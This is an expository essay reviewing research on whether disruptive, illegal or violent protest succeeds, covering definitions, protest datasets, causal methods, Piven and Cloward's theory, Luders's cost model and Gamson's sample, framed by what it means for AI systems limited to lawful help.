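# Do disruptive and illegal protest tactics succeed? The evidence, and what it implies for AI limited to lawful help

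## Disruption, illegality, violence and success: what the studies measure

Protest is public, collective action to press a demand on a government, a company or fellow citizens. Most protesters stay within the law and march, hold rallies, sign petitions, boycott firms, or strike where strikes are legal. Others block roads, occupy buildings, break windows or fight the police, often because they believe the authorities ignore anything milder. Since at least the 1970s, social scientists have studied whether these methods win more than lawful ones or mainly drive away support. They have used historical samples of protest groups, datasets covering many countries, chance variation in weather and timing, and survey experiments in which people read about different protests and then report their views.

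The question also bears on the design of law-following AI, meaning systems built to refuse illegal orders and illegal means. If such systems become a normal part of political organising, they will help with petitions and permitted marches but not with a sit-in that breaches trespass law. Whether society would lose much moral progress as a result depends a good deal on what illegal protest has achieved that lawful protest could not have.

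Researchers disagree about whether disruptive, illegal or violent protest succeeds. In their 2024 review *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, the psychologists Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues suggest that some findings conflict only because scholars have defined an effective protest differently. For example, it could be true both that a riot moved one city's voters toward a reform and that violent campaigns generally fail to bring down governments. A campaign is a connected series of protest actions, over months or years, with a stated political goal.

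### Three properties of a protest

A disruptive protest interrupts ordinary activity, as a strike or a blockade does. An illegal protest breaks a law in force at the time and place, whether or not anyone comes to harm. In a violent protest, protesters injure people or damage property. In public argument these words often stand in for one another, yet a protest can easily have one of the properties and lack another. Legality and violence together give four combinations:

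| | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal** | A march with a permit | Lawful self-defence by marchers under attack |
| **Illegal** | A sit-in at a segregated lunch counter, before 1964 | A riot |

Lawful violence by protesters is rare, because legal systems seldom let private individuals use force except to defend against an attack. Much of the argument over civil disobedience concerns nonviolent lawbreaking, such as sit-ins.

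Disruption has no row or column of its own because it can occur in any of the four cells. A teachers' strike, for example, closes schools and forces parents to find childcare whether or not the strike is legal. Teachers can strike legally in Illinois, one of the 12 US states that permit public employees to strike, according to *Overview How Different States Respond to Public Sector Labor Unrest* on the labour-law blog OnLabor. Teachers' strikes are unlawful in West Virginia, Oklahoma and Arizona, according to *The Legal Landscape of Public Sector Strikes* (2025), a guide from the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union. Thousands of teachers in those three states struck anyway in 2018. Education Week reports that schools shut across each state and that teachers in all three received a pay raise.

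A protest can also be illegal and disrupt almost nothing, as when people march quietly along an empty pavement without the permit their city requires.

### The same act, legal here and illegal there

Whether a protest is legal depends on where and when it happens. In Germany, according to Eurofound's *Working life country profile for Germany*, a strike is lawful only if it pursues an aim that a collective agreement between union and employer could settle, so a strike against government policy is unlawful. In Italy, the constitution protects the right to strike, and the Constitutional Court accepted purely political strikes as legitimate in 1962, according to Eurofound's *Working life country profile for Italy*. Joining a collective stoppage against a pension law is therefore unlawful for a factory worker in Munich but lawful for one in Milan. Within one place, the rules can also depend on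 the worker's occupation and the strike's timing. Public employees in Hawaii may strike only after they have exhausted a dispute procedure, waited 60 days from a fact-finder's report and given 10 days' notice, and Hawaii's firefighters may not strike at all.

The category "illegal" also includes actions with very different legal risks. Those responsible for an unlawful strike in Germany can face claims for damages and court injunctions. In American states that ban strikes by public employees, penalties range from fines and dismissal to jail (Education Week, 2023).

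Laws also change, sometimes because of the protest itself. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, two Black customers at a McCrory's variety store asked for service at its whites-only lunch counter and stayed when the manager told them to leave. The state courts upheld a trespass conviction. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade discrimination at such counters. That December, in *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, along with others from a department-store tearoom in Little Rock, because it found that the Act "substitutes a right for a crime".

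The case also shows that it can be hard to say what the law was at the time of a protest. Some of the justices believed that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, had given Black customers this right all along, which would mean the sit-in was never punishable. Others disagreed, and the Court left the question undecided. When comparing tactics, though, it makes sense to use the law as police and local courts applied it, because that is what exposed protesters to arrest.

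Legislators can also tighten the law after an illegal strike. In 1985 nearly 10,000 Mississippi teachers went on strike in defiance of a court order, and a few of them briefly went to jail. Lawmakers responded by explicitly banning strikes by school workers, but a group of school bus drivers in Greenville still stopped work for two days in 2021.

### How psychologists sort tactics

Social psychologists mostly ask whether a protest follows the accepted norms of a society, a broader matter than whether it follows the law. Shuman, Saguy and colleagues, in *Disrupting the System Constructively*, combined that question with the one about violence, and the later review by Shuman and colleagues keeps the resulting typology:

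- **Normative nonviolent protest** stays within both the law and social custom. Peaceful demonstrations, rallies and petitions are examples.
- **Nonnormative nonviolent protest** breaks norms or laws in order to disrupt normal cooperation, without direct harm to people or property. Sit-ins, road blockades, civil disobedience and strikes go here.
- **Violent protest** causes direct harm to people or property, as riots do.

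The reviewers mention "normative violent" action as a theoretical fourth type but set it aside, because in practice it means force by the police or the army.

This typology can put lawful and unlawful protests in the same class. A lawful strike counts as nonnormative, as does an unlawful road blockade, because both withdraw the cooperation that daily life depends on. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, in which Black residents of the Alabama city stopped riding its segregated buses, is nonnormative for the same reason. Evidence that nonnormative protest moves opponents therefore does not show that lawbreaking moves them. The effect might come from disruption, which lawful strikers can also cause. The typology can also make lawful protest look less effective than it is, because it excludes lawful strikes from the normative class and leaves marches and petitions.

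Psychologists also differ on which tactics count as normative. *Modes of Ingroup Identification* follows a 1990 definition by Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam, under which normative action falls within a society's laws, customs and codes of conduct, and it gives sit-ins and strikes as examples. Two papers can therefore report opposite results about "normative protest" even when their findings about sit-ins agree, if only one of them counts sit-ins as normative.

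Studies also define violence differently. *Nonviolent Action and its Misconceptions* defines nonviolent action as collective pressure outside institutional channels, without physical force or the threat of it against people. Smashing an empty police car would be nonviolent under that definition but violent under the one Shuman and colleagues use.

### What the datasets record

Most large protest datasets record violence, but few record legality. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which tracks political violence and demonstrations worldwide, sorts demonstrations by whether participants engaged in violence or destruction and by how others treated them. Its published list of columns has none for whether an event was lawful. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*, for a dataset of American protests, include fields for arrests, injuries, deaths and property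 damage, but none for legality. *Dynamics of Collective Action, United States, 1960-1995* (Olzak, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) covers protests reported in the *New York Times* and has variables for police involvement and reported violence.

Datasets that cover many countries follow the same pattern. *Days of Rage* (Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis) introduced NAVCO 3.0, which contains more than 100,000 observations from 21 countries between 1991 and 2012. Coders read newswire reports and marked each action by an anti-government campaign as violent, nonviolent or mixed, then sorted the nonviolent actions into types such as protest, noncooperation and nonviolent intervention. A strike counts as noncooperation whether or not it is legal. According to the *MM codebook*, coders for the Mass Mobilization dataset answer a single yes-or-no question about violence against the state, and "yes" covers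 property damage and anything more serious.

The base codebook of Germany's Institute for Protest and Social Movement Studies, ipb (2021), uses legality only once, in a rule about which events to include. Coders skip the routine protests that parties stage during election campaigns unless the protests are illegal or violent. The codebook has a variable for violence during a demonstration but none for whether an event was illegal.

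The boundaries also differ between datasets. When a crowd breaks a coffee shop's windows to make a political point, the Crowd Counting Consortium records a "direct action". It avoids the word "riot" and does not treat property damage as incompatible with nonviolence. ACLED classifies the same event as a riot. It also classifies blocking a road with a barricade or burning tyres as a riot, though people who block the road with their bodies can count as peaceful. Both groups cover strikes, the clearest example of legal disruption, only in part. ACLED leaves them out unless a demonstration accompanies them, and the Consortium stopped collecting them in April 2023.

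Researchers can fall back on arrests as a proxy for illegality, but they are a poor one. Police sometimes detain people at lawful marches and sometimes don't break up unlawful blockades. The Consortium's coders also don't count citations as arrests, so their arrest data omit a protester who receives only a court summons for trespass.

The best-known comparisons put permitted marches and unlawful sit-ins in the same "nonviolent" category. In a dictatorship that bans opposition rallies, nearly everything in that category is illegal. If nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones, that may be evidence about the effect of violence, but it doesn't show whether lawful protest works better than nonviolent lawbreaking, which is the comparison that matters most for an AI system limited to lawful help.

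### What counts as success

Outcomes differ in how directly they follow from a protest. The most direct is attention, such as news stories, online searches or a question in parliament. Public opinion comes next, and includes what people think of the cause and what they think of the protesters. Votes are less direct. Then the target may concede a demand, as when an employer agrees to raise pay, and a legislature may pass a law. A law still needs enforcement. In October 1964, months after the Civil Rights Act had taken effect, South Carolina and Arkansas were still defending their sit-in convictions before the Supreme Court. The least direct outcome is lasting cultural change, when hardly anyone will publicly defend a practice that people once defended.

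Immediate outcomes, such as a shift in a poll the following week, are easier to attribute to a particular protest because other causes have had little time to interfere. They also matter less, since attention that changes nothing does little for the people the protest was meant to help. A change in culture over thirty years may be the whole aim, but by then many other events could have contributed to it.

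Scholars have divided this range in different ways. The sociologist William Gamson asked whether each group in his American sample came to be accepted by its opponents as a legitimate voice, and whether its constituents gained new advantages. Chenoweth and colleagues grade a government's response on a seven-level scale, from full concessions to physical repression with intent to kill. Shuman and colleagues sort outcomes into policy change and mobilisation, which means support for the protest or willingness to join it. Lawful, peaceful protest seems to do better on mobilisation, while disruption seems to do better at winning policy support from opponents. They count both poll answers in favour of a reform and the reform itself as policy change, and warn that a result for one may not hold for the other.

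A hypothetical campaign illustrates the difficulty. Tenants in a city of 300,000 want the council to ban winter evictions. They illegally sit down on the main bridge on six weekday mornings and hurt no one.

| Measure | Before the blockades | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: local news stories about evictions, per month | 3 | 60 |
| Opinion of the cause: residents who favour a ban | 44% | 50% |
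| Opinion of the protesters: residents who approve of the tenants' group | 40% | 25% |
| Votes: allies of the tenants on the 20-seat council | 9 | 7 |
| Conceded demand | The council refuses to negotiate | The council promises a ban if the blockades stop |
| Law | None | The ban passes, 11 votes to 9 |
| Enforcement: evictions each winter | 500 | 470 |
| Cultural change: residents who call winter evictions wrong | 35% | 70%, twenty years later |

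Pollsters will find a public backlash (a turn of opinion or votes against protesters or their cause) if they ask about the group, but progress if they ask about the ban. The protest looks like a failure in the election results and a success in the council's minutes. A family facing eviction in January would notice little difference, because the city hired no one to enforce the ban. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the later change in attitudes the tenants caused.

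### Why raw success rates mislead

Even with a single measure of success, such as whether a demand was conceded, comparing the success rates of lawful and illegal campaigns will mislead if campaigners choose their tactics partly by their chances. Groups with allies in government tend to write letters and book meetings, while groups that have only ever been refused are more likely to block a road. The success rates then mix the effect of the tactic with the effect of the circumstances, which is known as the selection problem.

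In a hypothetical set of 200 campaigns, half face a receptive government, half face a hostile one, and breaking the law raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points in either setting.

| | Lawful campaigns | Successes | Illegal campaigns | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive government | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Hostile government | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

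Someone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that lawbreaking lowers a campaign's chance of success by 20 points, when in this example it raises that chance in every group. The comparison can also overstate the benefit of illegal tactics. If protesters tend to escalate when they sense that a government is about to give in, those tactics will appear to have caused victories that would have happened anyway.

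Researchers can compare cases with similar levels of hostility if they can measure it, but often they cannot. *Can the Black Lives Matter Movement Reduce Racial Disparities?* (2023), a study of online fundraising for medical costs, tested whether a protest in a county narrowed the gap in donations between Black patients and others. A county's culture of empathy or racism influences both its protests and its donations, but no dataset records that culture directly. Simply comparing counties could therefore understate the protests' effect.

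### Three designs that get around selection

The ideal remedy would be to assign tactics to movements at random, but researchers can do that only in a laboratory or a survey. In a natural experiment, they use an accident of timing, place or weather instead. Suppose activists plan to blockade roads in 20 similar towns, but a broken railway bridge keeps them out of 10. A month later, support for their cause averages 46% in the towns they reached and 42% in the towns they missed. If the bridge failed for reasons unrelated to local politics, the 4-point difference is a fair estimate of the blockades' effect, though chance differences between the two groups of towns could still skew it. If the damaged line served mainly rural, conservative towns, the estimate is worthless. Even with a good accident, researchers can usually compare protest only with no protest. To learn what the same activists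 would have achieved with a lawful march in each town, they need an accident that changes the tactic.

An instrumental variable is a factor that shifts protest and that researchers assume affects the outcome in no other way. Rain is a common choice. Suppose organisers plan protests in 100 towns on the same day and rain falls on 50 of them. In the dry towns 40 of the 50 protests go ahead, and in the wet towns only 20 do, so rain cuts the chance of a protest from 80% to 40%. Economists call this link the first stage. In a referendum some weeks later, the reform that the protesters want wins 52% of the vote in the dry towns and 50% in the wet ones. The 2 extra points come from a difference of only 0.4 protests per town, so the estimate for one protest is

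(52 − 50) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 5 percentage points.

The estimate applies only to towns where the weather decided whether people protested, not to those whose residents would have marched through a storm. It is biased if rain also affects the vote in another way, for instance by flooding homes and turning residents against the council. It is also more sensitive to chance differences when the first stage is weak, meaning that rain has little effect on whether a protest happens. With the numbers above, a chance gap of half a point in the vote between wet and dry towns shifts the estimate by 1.25 points. If rain had lowered the chance of a protest only from 80% to 76%, the same gap would shift it by 12.5 points.

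That last danger arose in the crowdfunding study, which used rainfall in this way. The average county in its data had only 0.03 protests a day, or about one a month, so there were few for rain to prevent. Whether the first stage was statistically significant depended on the mathematical form used for rainfall. An estimate that depends on such a choice deserves less trust than its standard error suggests.

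Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose activists blockade the port of one town, and support for their cause there rises from 40% to 47%. Over the same months, support in a similar town without a blockade rises from 42% to 45%. The first town would probably have gained 3 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the blockade is 7 − 3 = 4 points. Comparing the two towns only after the blockade would have given 2 points. The method assumes that without the blockade, support would have changed by the same amount in both towns. Researchers can check whether it did in earlier years, but that doesn't guarantee it would have continued to. If people in the second town watched the blockade on television and changed their minds too, the subtraction removes part of the effect.

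*Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (Gelauff and Goel, 2023) makes a looser comparison of this type in Austin, Texas, where residents used an online platform to tell the city how they would divide its budget. Opinion on police funding shifted in 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis and protests spread across the country. The shift was far larger than any the researchers had observed in 14 other budgeting votes on their platform, and changes in who responded could not explain it. It persisted in 2021, and the gap between opposing views had widened. People therefore probably did change their minds, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the protests from that of the murder, because the two came within days of each other. It also cannot separate the effect of peaceful marches from that of riots.

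## The theory that breaking rules gives poor people leverage

In *Poor People's Movements*, the American social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward (1977) made an influential argument that defiance works where ordinary politics fails. They studied the movements of unemployed people and industrial workers in the 1930s, the southern civil rights movement, and the welfare recipients' movement of the 1960s. They concluded that poor people had won their gains through mass defiance, and that the organisations built in their name had mostly hindered them.

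### How withdrawing cooperation becomes power

Poor people can vote, but Piven and Cloward argue that officials can usually ignore a poor group that keeps to normal channels, because wealth shapes who takes part in elections and what choices they get. The group can still refuse to cooperate. Landlords depend on tenants paying rent, and welfare offices depend on applicants waiting their turn. If enough people stop at once, the institution stalls. Piven and Cloward call this disruption, which they define as withdrawing a contribution on which others depend. In a 2020 interview with Phenomenal World, Piven applied the idea more broadly, saying that schools, healthcare and housing all rest on cooperation and that everyone has the power to withdraw it.

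The power people gain by withholding their contribution to an institution depends on whether others need that contribution, whether the people affected have anything to concede, and whether the protesters can protect themselves from reprisals. The poor are usually weak on all three. Many have marginal jobs or none, their landlords and employers may have little to give, and the police can beat or jail them. Some have so small a role in any institution that the only thing they can withhold is public order, by rioting.

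Even a serious disruption may not win concessions from a government. In settled times, officials ignore trouble in unimportant places and repress it in important ones. They concede mainly when economic upheaval has loosened voters' old loyalties, because they then cannot tell which groups' support they need to keep. They also offer protest leaders official posts and formal grievance procedures. Once protest subsides, officials take back some of the concessions. The reforms that last tend to be ones powerful groups can accept. Large employers, for instance, fought unions and then found them useful for keeping discipline.

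In this theory, people can break rules without breaking the law. Piven and Cloward's own examples include farmers who keep produce off the market to raise its price and doctors who refuse treatment until they are paid. When New York's tenement commissioner tried to enforce the housing codes under Mayor LaGuardia, five savings banks threatened to vacate the 400 buildings they owned on the Lower East Side, and the commissioner gave way. A bank can disrupt a city by using its property rights, but people who own nothing are more likely to need to break the law to do so.

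### The unemployed in the Great Depression

Piven and Cloward's chapter on the unemployed follows the whole sequence. When the Depression began, public relief was meagre and accepting it was shameful, and fourteen state constitutions denied paupers the vote. The number of unemployed people rose from 429,000 in October 1929 to 9 million two years later. Most suffered quietly at first, but then crowds, often including Communist organisers, began to stop evictions. In Chicago, when jobless men who spent their days in neighbourhood halls heard of an eviction, they marched to the address and carried the furniture back inside.

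In August 1931 one of these confrontations in Chicago left three people dead and three policemen injured. The mayor promptly ordered a moratorium on evictions. One official later recalled telling the city's leading businessmen on a Saturday that only jobs for the evicted men would stop the unrest. The businessmen said they had no money, but they found it by Monday, and 300 of the men went to work in the parks.

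Crowds also besieged relief offices, where staff often paid them to get rid of them. Observers who watched five New York offices for thirty days recorded 196 demands by unemployed groups, and officials granted 107 of them. The cost of relief nationwide rose from $71 million in 1929 to $171 million in 1931. As tax revenue fell, mayors and bankers began lobbying Washington for help. Franklin Roosevelt won the 1932 election by almost seven million votes, many of them from the big cities, and in May 1933 the federal government put $500 million into emergency relief. The average monthly grant per family nearly doubled in two years, from $15.15 to $29.33. In Colorado, which had repeatedly failed to pay its share, crowds rioted in relief centres and drove frightened senators from their chamber in the winter of 1934. Two weeks later the legislature passed a relief bill.

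Officials meanwhile found calmer ways to deal with the movement. Chicago opened a central complaints office in 1933 and barred delegations from the local relief stations. New York limited delegations to between three and five people and forbade staff to grant relief while a delegation was in the building. Most local leaders accepted such rules, and some took government jobs. Their national organisation, the Workers' Alliance of America, claimed 600,000 members by the end of 1936 and concentrated on lobbying. By then Roosevelt had replaced direct federal relief with public works, which employed about 2.5 million people in 1936 while nearly 10 million remained unemployed. Congress overwhelmingly rejected the Alliance's $6 billion relief bill.

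The events fit the theory, but the slump itself could also explain the federal relief programme. It drove people into relief offices, but it also emptied city treasuries and turned voters against President Hoover. A new president facing at least 12 million unemployed might have paid for relief even if nobody had stormed a relief office. Lawful pressure was strong too. A Pittsburgh priest drew some 60,000 people to a stadium rally for public works and relief. The concessions in Chicago and Colorado are better evidence that disruption works than the federal programme is, because they came within days or weeks of a particular confrontation and from the officials who had faced it.

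### The dispute over organisation

Many critics accepted that protest mattered but rejected the book's attack on organisation. The usual argument for a permanent organisation is that it pools many people's small resources, uses them strategically, and keeps going after the excitement fades. The historian Eric Hobsbawm objected in his review that the poor need policies and organisations able to carry them out, as well as a means of pressure. Another reviewer blamed the failures on bad leaders rather than on organisation itself.

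In the introduction to their 1979 paperback, Piven and Cloward replied that mass-membership organisations tend to produce the kind of leader the reviewer disliked. These organisations need money and recognition to survive. The poor can supply little of either, but officials offer both to leaders who restrain their followers. Piven and Cloward did not object to coordination, and noted that southern civil rights leaders had coordinated mass action without building a large formal membership. They also granted that the industrial unions had lasted and still protected workers, but attributed this to their members' unusually strong position in mass production.

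Herbert Benjamin, the Alliance's former organisational secretary, objected more concretely in a letter to Piven and Cloward. Its members had besieged congressmen in their offices, picketed and gone to jail, and had helped to unseat the chairman of the House Rules Committee. Benjamin thought it more useful to win decent national standards than to disrupt a local relief office over one person's grievance, since politicians in Washington set policies and budgets. Piven and Cloward answered that the relief offices were political institutions too, and that legislators had acted because of the trouble there.

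Their best evidence comes from the recession of 1937–38. Small protests broke out across the country, apparently in cities where the unemployed had not organised before, while little happened in New York or Chicago, where the Alliance had been strong. This fits the idea that organisation had weakened the movement. But New York and Chicago had also spent years building procedures to absorb complaints, which could have limited protest even without the Alliance.

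*Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique in the magazine Dissent, points out that Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions, in response to the strike wave of 1946–47, the largest in American history. If disruption on that scale can end in defeat, its size alone does not determine what protesters win. Piven and Cloward accept that disruption provokes a backlash, but say a movement should be judged by whether it gains on balance, given what was possible at the time. That standard is reasonable but hard to apply, because nobody observes what a quieter movement would have won. Four movements are also too few to settle whether organisation helps. Gamson's larger sample of protest groups allows a broader comparison.

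### When a target gives in

Piven and Cloward mostly explain concessions from the protesters' side. The political scientist Joseph Luders starts from the target instead. Luders (2010), in *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, asks why businesses and officials ever give in to demands. The answer, as Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, summarise it, is that they weigh two costs. The disruption cost, D, is what the movement's actions will cost the target if it holds out. The concession cost, C, is what the target expects to lose by giving in, such as customers or voters who oppose the change. In its simplest form, a target concedes when

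D > C.

Both costs are what the target perceives them to be, so the same tactic can work on one target but not another. Suppose a campaign boycotts two firms to get them to open jobs they reserve for white workers. Each firm expects that agreeing would anger white customers or staff and cost it $10,000.

| | Department store | Machine-parts factory |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly sales to boycotters | $15,000 | $0 |
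| Weekly profit lost, at a 20% margin | $3,000 | $0 |
| Expected length of boycott | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Disruption cost, D | $30,000 | $0 |
| Concession cost, C | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Prediction | Concedes | Refuses |

The inequality doesn't depend on whether a tactic is legal. The boycott makes the store give in without anyone breaking a law. The factory would also give in to a lawful five-day strike by its own workers that cost it $4,000 a day, because the $20,000 total exceeds the $10,000 threshold. Protesters who illegally blocked its gates for five days would impose the same cost.

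Legality matters indirectly, because the police can clear an illegal blockade but can't end a lawful strike. If they clear the gate after an hour, each blockade costs the factory about $500, and the protesters would have to come back on 21 mornings, probably facing arrest each time, before D passed C. But unemployed protesters can't strike at the factory or boycott it. Unless they can persuade its workers or customers to act for them, a blockade may be their only way to cost it money. On this model, lawbreaking adds most for groups that have no lawful leverage and no allies who have it.

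The historian Kevin Young (2024) argues that the civil rights movement won because it hurt white business owners, through the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, the boycott of Birmingham businesses in 1963 and many smaller boycotts. King (2011) expects disruption to work especially well on companies, because a few managers make the decisions. But neither the Montgomery nor the Birmingham boycott is a clear example of lawful pressure. Alabama prosecutors charged Montgomery's leaders under a state law against boycotts, and the Birmingham boycott ran alongside marches and sit-ins that led to mass arrests.

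Luders's full model also considers how large the costs of disruption and concession are, as well as which is larger. When both are low, the target follows local custom. When both are high, Luders expects it to waver between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If the store's white customers threatened their own boycott that would cost the owner $28,000, the inequality would still predict surrender, but the owner might well spend months trying to placate both sides.

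Disruption can also discourage concessions. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020), in its review of the research, reports that Fabio Rojas found in 2006 that more disruptive Black-led protests at American universities made it harder for sympathetic administrators to support the protesters' demands. An administrator who might have agreed to a petition may refuse during an occupation to avoid appearing to reward it.

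Turner and De Fazio tested the model on Northern Ireland, where Catholics campaigned in 1968 for fair access to public housing and an equal vote in local elections. That October, marchers in Derry defied a ban, and television cameras filmed police attacking them with batons. Within seven weeks the government announced reforms to housing allocation but withheld the equal local vote, the kind of partial concession Luders expects from a target under pressure from both sides. William Craig, the minister who had imposed the ban, did not fit the model. He faced high costs whether he conceded or resisted, so he should have wavered, but he opposed the movement throughout and for years after losing office. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model must also include emotional and ideological costs. That would explain Craig's behavior, but unless researchers can measure such costs beforehand, they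 can explain any refusal afterwards by assuming the costs were high.

### Riots, welfare and police spending

Researchers could test the theory statistically using the riots in American cities in the 1960s. Piven and Cloward argued in 1971 that officials expand welfare to buy off unrest. If they were right, welfare should have grown more where unrest was greater. Most studies looked at Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash benefit for poor families.

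Wasow recounts that the early results conflicted. Some scholars, including Hicks and Swank in 1983, found that governments had responded to unrest with more social spending. Others, including Albritton in 1979, found serious flaws in earlier work or no effect. AFDC rolls grew across the country in those years, partly because of court rulings and changes in federal rules, so a rise after a riot is weak evidence that the riot caused it. Richard Fording found in 1997 that political violence by African Americans did lead to higher AFDC spending, but only under specific conditions. This is roughly what Piven and Cloward's argument implies, and it could help explain why studies that estimated a single average effect disagreed.

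Fording (2001), in *The Political Response to Black Insurgency*, then asked why states had responded as they did. On a pluralist view, unrest alerts officials to grievances, which they try to relieve. On a social control view, officials mainly want order and will use benefits, prisons or both to get it. Fording used yearly state data from the 1960s and 1970s to estimate how Black political violence was related to the proportion of people receiving AFDC and the proportion in prison. The results largely supported the social control view, which implies that protesters may face harsher punishment along with a welfare gain after a riot. However, worsening poverty could have raised both unrest and welfare rolls. Because the study measures violence, it also cannot show whether nonviolent lawbreaking has the same effect.

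Several studies from the 1970s (by Button, by Feagin and Hahn, and by Welch, among others) linked the riots to higher police spending or other coercive measures. The riots may not have produced that response by themselves. *Frontlash* (Weaver 2007) traces it to politicians who had fought civil rights legislation and lost, then took up crime as a new issue. Many people had first blamed the riots on Black Americans' lack of political rights, but these politicians recast them as a problem of law enforcement. Skrentny (1996) found that the same sense of crisis also helped persuade white business and political leaders to support affirmative action. Riots pressured officials to act, but the rioters had little control over whether officials responded with jobs and welfare or with more police.

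## Gamson's sample of American protest groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson used statistics to examine the dispute over disruption and organisation, comparing 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He wrote the book as a critique of pluralism, the view that American politics is open to any group that organises and bargains. Pluralists expected moderate groups to do better than disruptive ones, and Gamson found roughly the opposite. He printed his raw data in an appendix (Giugni and Yamasaki, *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, 2009), so other researchers could check his conclusions. An enlarged edition in 1990 included several of their reanalyses.

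### How Gamson chose and coded the groups

Gamson chose the groups at random from the hundreds that existed in the period, according to *What Works?* (Fuller 2005), a review of research on nonviolent action. Random selection helps because people tend to remember the movements that won, so a list of famous ones would exaggerate how often protest succeeds. Gamson called the groups in his sample, many of which were trade unions, "challenging groups" because they pressed their demands from outside the established political system.

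Gamson took his information on each group from other scholars' histories where he could and used primary sources only as a last resort. In Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981), *Three Perspectives on Three Books*, he acknowledges a drawback of this method, quoting his own admission that he had "ripped each from its historical context".

Of his two measures of success, acceptance required a group's antagonists to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests, while new advantages could come either during the challenge or in its aftermath. Together they give four possible outcomes:

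| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption | Collapse |

An employer who recognises a dockworkers' union and raises pay has given a full response. If he recognises the union but pays no more, he has co-opted it. If he raises pay so that the dockers will lose interest in having a union, he has preempted it.

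Acceptance can therefore count as success even when a group achieves none of its policy goals, as the sociologist Goldstone (2004) notes. New advantages are closer to what most protesters want, but they are harder to attribute to the group. According to Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994), Gamson made little use of the four-way table and mostly examined acceptance and new advantages separately.

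### What went with success

By Fuller's account, 26 of the 53 groups (49%) won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and groups that split into factions did worse. Groups that tried to displace their opponents, for instance by overthrowing the government or taking over a company, usually failed.

Gamson's results on organisation conflict with Piven and Cloward's view that formal organisations hold poor people back. According to *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* (2024), a student essay that cites Gamson's figures, centralised groups with a bureaucratic structure won new advantages 75% of the time, while groups with neither feature did so 15% of the time. But some of the organisation may have followed from the success, because a group that is already winning attracts members and money,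 and can then afford an office and a staff.

*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) reports that groups using violence, or disruptive methods more generally, also did better on both acceptance and new advantages. Gamson's broader category of "constraints" includes strikes and boycotts, many of which were lawful, so results for that category can link success to pressure, but not to lawbreaking.

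### How few groups were violent

Gamson distinguished two patterns of violence. Some groups were attacked by the authorities or hostile third parties and could not or did not fight back. Others fought, although it was not always clear who had started it. All the passive victims failed, while the groups that fought succeeded slightly more often than average.

Fewer than 30% of the 53 groups, at most 15, had any violent encounters. That total includes both fighters and victims, which Gamson's 1981 summary doesn't count separately. The hypothetical split below is consistent with his totals and shows how much the results can depend on a few cases.

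| Illustrative split | Groups | Won new advantages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fought | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Were attacked and did not fight | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Met no violence | 38 | 20 | 53% |
| All | 53 | 26 | 49% |

The fighters in this example lead the groups that met no violence by 22 percentage points. But if a historian looked again at two of the six winners and decided that they had really failed, the fighters' rate would become

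(6 − 2) / 8 = 50%,

and their lead would disappear. Moving two of the 38 groups that met no violence would change that row's rate by only about 5 points. The problem remains whatever the true split was. Even if all 15 groups had been fighters, moving two of them would shift the success rate by 13 points.

Chance could also produce a lead of this size. If fighting made no difference and the 26 successes fell at random among the 46 groups that were not passive victims, any given eight of those groups would include six or more successful groups about 22% of the time.

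The victims' record is harder to explain as luck. Seven groups drawn at random from the 53 would all be failures less than 1% of the time. Still, their record doesn't show that they would have won by fighting back. Opponents may have attacked them because they were already weak and had nobody to defend them.

### Violence as a sign of strength

Gamson rejected the conclusion that violence works, and said the small number of cases was not his only reason for caution. He thought the results counted against the common belief that people turn to violence out of frustration and weakness. He believed the groups that fought were impatient because they were confident and felt their power growing. Violence was a central strategy for at most one or two of them. According to the student essay, which cites the book, they used it as a minor addition to nonviolent tactics, and against targets much weaker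 than themselves.

If this is right, the success rates are weak evidence of what violence achieves. A strong union is more likely both to fight strikebreakers and to win its strike, so violence and victory could be correlated even if the fighting contributed nothing. Here the selection problem would make violence look more effective than it is.

Gamson also thought violence might help only where the public was already inclined to excuse it. Wasow quotes the condition from Gamson's book, that "public sentiment neutralizes the normal deviance of the action". For example, a town that hates a railroad company may forgive people who fight its guards, but a less popular group could lose supporters over the same kind of fight.

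Many later writers dropped these qualifications. John Williams compiled more than a hundred articles and reviews that cited Gamson's book or two related ones. Among them was a 1975 review in which Alford and Friedland cited the study in support of the view that groups using violence achieve the most notable successes. Gamson wrote in 1981 that such uncritical simplification bothered him more than criticism did. His colleague Charles Tilly, introducing the same collection, warned that fragile findings could become accepted facts without further investigation. But Tilly's own summary, that groups initiating violence did better than those receiving it, also simplified the result, because Gamson had not always been able to tell who struck first. Some of the "violent" groups may have acted in self-defence, which could have been lawful.

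### What the reanalyses found

Gamson mostly compared groups on one characteristic at a time. Such comparisons can't show whether violent groups won because they were violent or because, for example, they also had limited goals and many allies. Four later researchers or teams analyzed several characteristics together.

Steedly and Foley (1979) found in *The success of protest groups* that a group's goal mattered most. Groups that threatened to replace or destroy established groups usually lost, and groups with many strong alliances did better than those acting alone. Groups also did better if they had a specific, limited goal and no factions. Willingness to use sanctions against opponents came last among the five main predictors Giugni lists from their analysis.

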